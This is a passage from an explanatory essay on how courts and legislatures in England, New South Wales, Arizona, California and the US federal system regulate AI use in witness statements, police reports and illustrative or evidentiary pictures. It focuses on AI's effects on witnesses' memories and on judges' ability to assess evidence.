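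The Civil Justice Council's proposal on AI in witness statements changed during the year. In February, its *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) suggested that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, or altered, embellished, strengthened, diluted or rephrased the evidence. Spelling correction and transcription were exempt. Some respondents thought that cross-examination and the existing statement of truth might already be enough.

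Lawyers have complained that the new word "influenced" is unclear, and they fear that it could cover even routine preparation and research, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. Legal Futures reports that a group representing injury lawyers had objected to the February version partly because of the documents that witnesses rely on when writing their statements. A witness might consult a document without knowing that AI wrote it.

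The memory experiments support the broader word but also suggest that witnesses can't apply it reliably. Suppose the robbery witness discusses the crime with a chatbot for half an hour and then dictates a statement to her lawyer. AI generated none of her words, but the chatbot may have changed what she remembers, as happened in the experiment by Chan and colleagues. A rule limited to generated text would not cover her statement. But the results of Zindulka and colleagues suggest that she may not know which details came from the chatbot, so she could honestly but wrongly declare that AI had not influenced her.

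A witness could more easily answer questions about what she did, so courts could ask whether she discussed the event with an AI tool, whether she saw an AI picture of it, and when. Her answers would help a judge decide how much to trust her. The declaration could protect her memory only if she knew about it early enough to avoid the chatbot.

A declaration is also hard to test without earlier drafts. The witnesses in *Godwin* disclosed that a "digital assistant" had helped them, but the judge still couldn't find out what it had changed. The Civil Justice Council wrote in February that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers had to keep records of their interviews with witnesses.

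The Court of Appeal went further in *R v FGD*, saying that all witnesses should be firmly discouraged from using AI to prepare for giving evidence. It also suggested that police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate the practice. The law firm Dechert explains that English law already forbids coaching witnesses because coaching can contaminate their memories. Such advice can protect a witness's memory if the police give it at the first interview, before she has asked a chatbot to help her remember.

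New South Wales has a stricter rule. Its Supreme Court's practice note, which took effect in February 2025, forbids using generative AI to write or rephrase witness statements and requires each statement to disclose that nobody did so. The District Court of NSW's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the Supreme Court's note. The state's Local Court followed in January 2026, according to the Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note*.

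The ban protects a judge from polished wording that the witness would never have used, but AI could still affect the witness's memory. The ban allows "merely preparatory" work, which might include a long conversation with a chatbot before anyone drafts the statement. It also exempts transcription and translation, although mistakes in either can change what the witness appears to have said.

A witness needs the court's permission to prepare exhibits for her evidence with the help of generative AI, and the court may allow this only in exceptional cases. The application must identify the program and explain the benefit of using it. The practice note requires an expert who gets permission to keep a record of how the program was used, such as the prompts, but it doesn't require this for a witness's exhibit. For a picture of the robber, the prompts and earlier versions would be more useful to the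 court than the program's name, since they could show whether the jaw came from the witness or the officer.

### Rules about police reports

An officer may be the only witness to what he reports, and software now drafts some of these reports. In October 2026, police in Arizona arrested a man on suspicion of drunk driving. The officer's statement ended with a notice that he had used Truleo AI and that all the facts came from his own account. Henderson (2026) reports in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* that Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, couldn't tell whether AI had written all or part of the allegations, found no probable cause and released the man. Fenzel did not rule out the case returning to court, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

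The notice disclosed the use of AI but gave the commissioner no way to separate the officer's observations from the software's words, so he could only accept or distrust the report as a whole. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software invented anything, so the man may have gone free despite an accurate report.

In a second case, the officer had used Draft One, which drafts reports from body-camera audio. Fenzel gave the report limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed, but he still found probable cause for two misdemeanours. He rejected the felony charge because the report described no specific threats and recorded that the suspect had not moved towards the alleged victim, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026).

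Grigg (2026) reports in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies in November about their AI disclosures. The office admitted it didn't know exactly what judges wanted but offered a template. Officers who use it declare that AI served only as an "administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that all the facts came from their own investigation.

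The template is unlikely to solve Fenzel's problem, because every officer would use the same wording whether the AI had corrected two commas or written the whole narrative. The wording would also be misleading when software writes the first draft, because that is more than help with grammar. Even an AI that only organises an account can join separate observations into a persuasive story. The template therefore does not protect the officer's memory, and it does little to protect the commissioner's judgement.

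California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, is much closer to what a reviewer needs. It requires police agencies to disclose on each report that an officer used AI and to name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that its facts are correct. The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which audio or video the draft drew on. A defence lawyer can then try to find where a false threat first appeared by comparing the recording, the draft and the signed report.

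The law does less to protect the officer's memory. He may read a fluent AI draft before he has written anything down, and then remember its version of events. He could avoid this by first recording a short account in his own words. A reviewer could then also compare the draft with that account for events the camera did not capture.

### Rules about pictures in court

A lawyer in an American federal court might use an AI video to help jurors follow the robbery witness's testimony. Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, covers such *illustrative aids*. The judge may allow one unless dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its usefulness. The aid is not evidence, and jurors normally can't take it into their deliberations.

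That protects the jurors' judgement only in part, because they have already seen the video. A merely illustrative animation strongly influenced Rempel and Burke's mock jurors, although Bennett and colleagues found no significant effect in a longer trial. A judge could apply Rule 107 more effectively with a marked list of details. If the video shows the robber raising his fist and the witness never mentioned it, the judge can order the lawyer to remove that detail. The rule doesn't protect the witness's memory, and she may have watched the video several times while preparing to testify.

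Proposed Rule 707 would pose a different problem for a lawyer who offered the picture as evidence of what the robber looked like. The rule would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The federal judiciary published the draft for comment in August 2025, and under the usual timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027. The standards require sufficient facts and a reliable method. If a picture is based only on the statement, no facts support the details that the statement doesn't give, such as the shape of the nose. Nobody has published an error rate for text-to-image pictures made from witnesses' memories. A judge who applied the rule properly would probably exclude the picture.

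Both rules concern what happens in court, but the picture may do harm long before then. Neither rule would apply if a detective showed the AI face to a second witness on the day of the robbery. At trial, the jury might see only the second witness confidently identifying a man with the same nose as the AI face.
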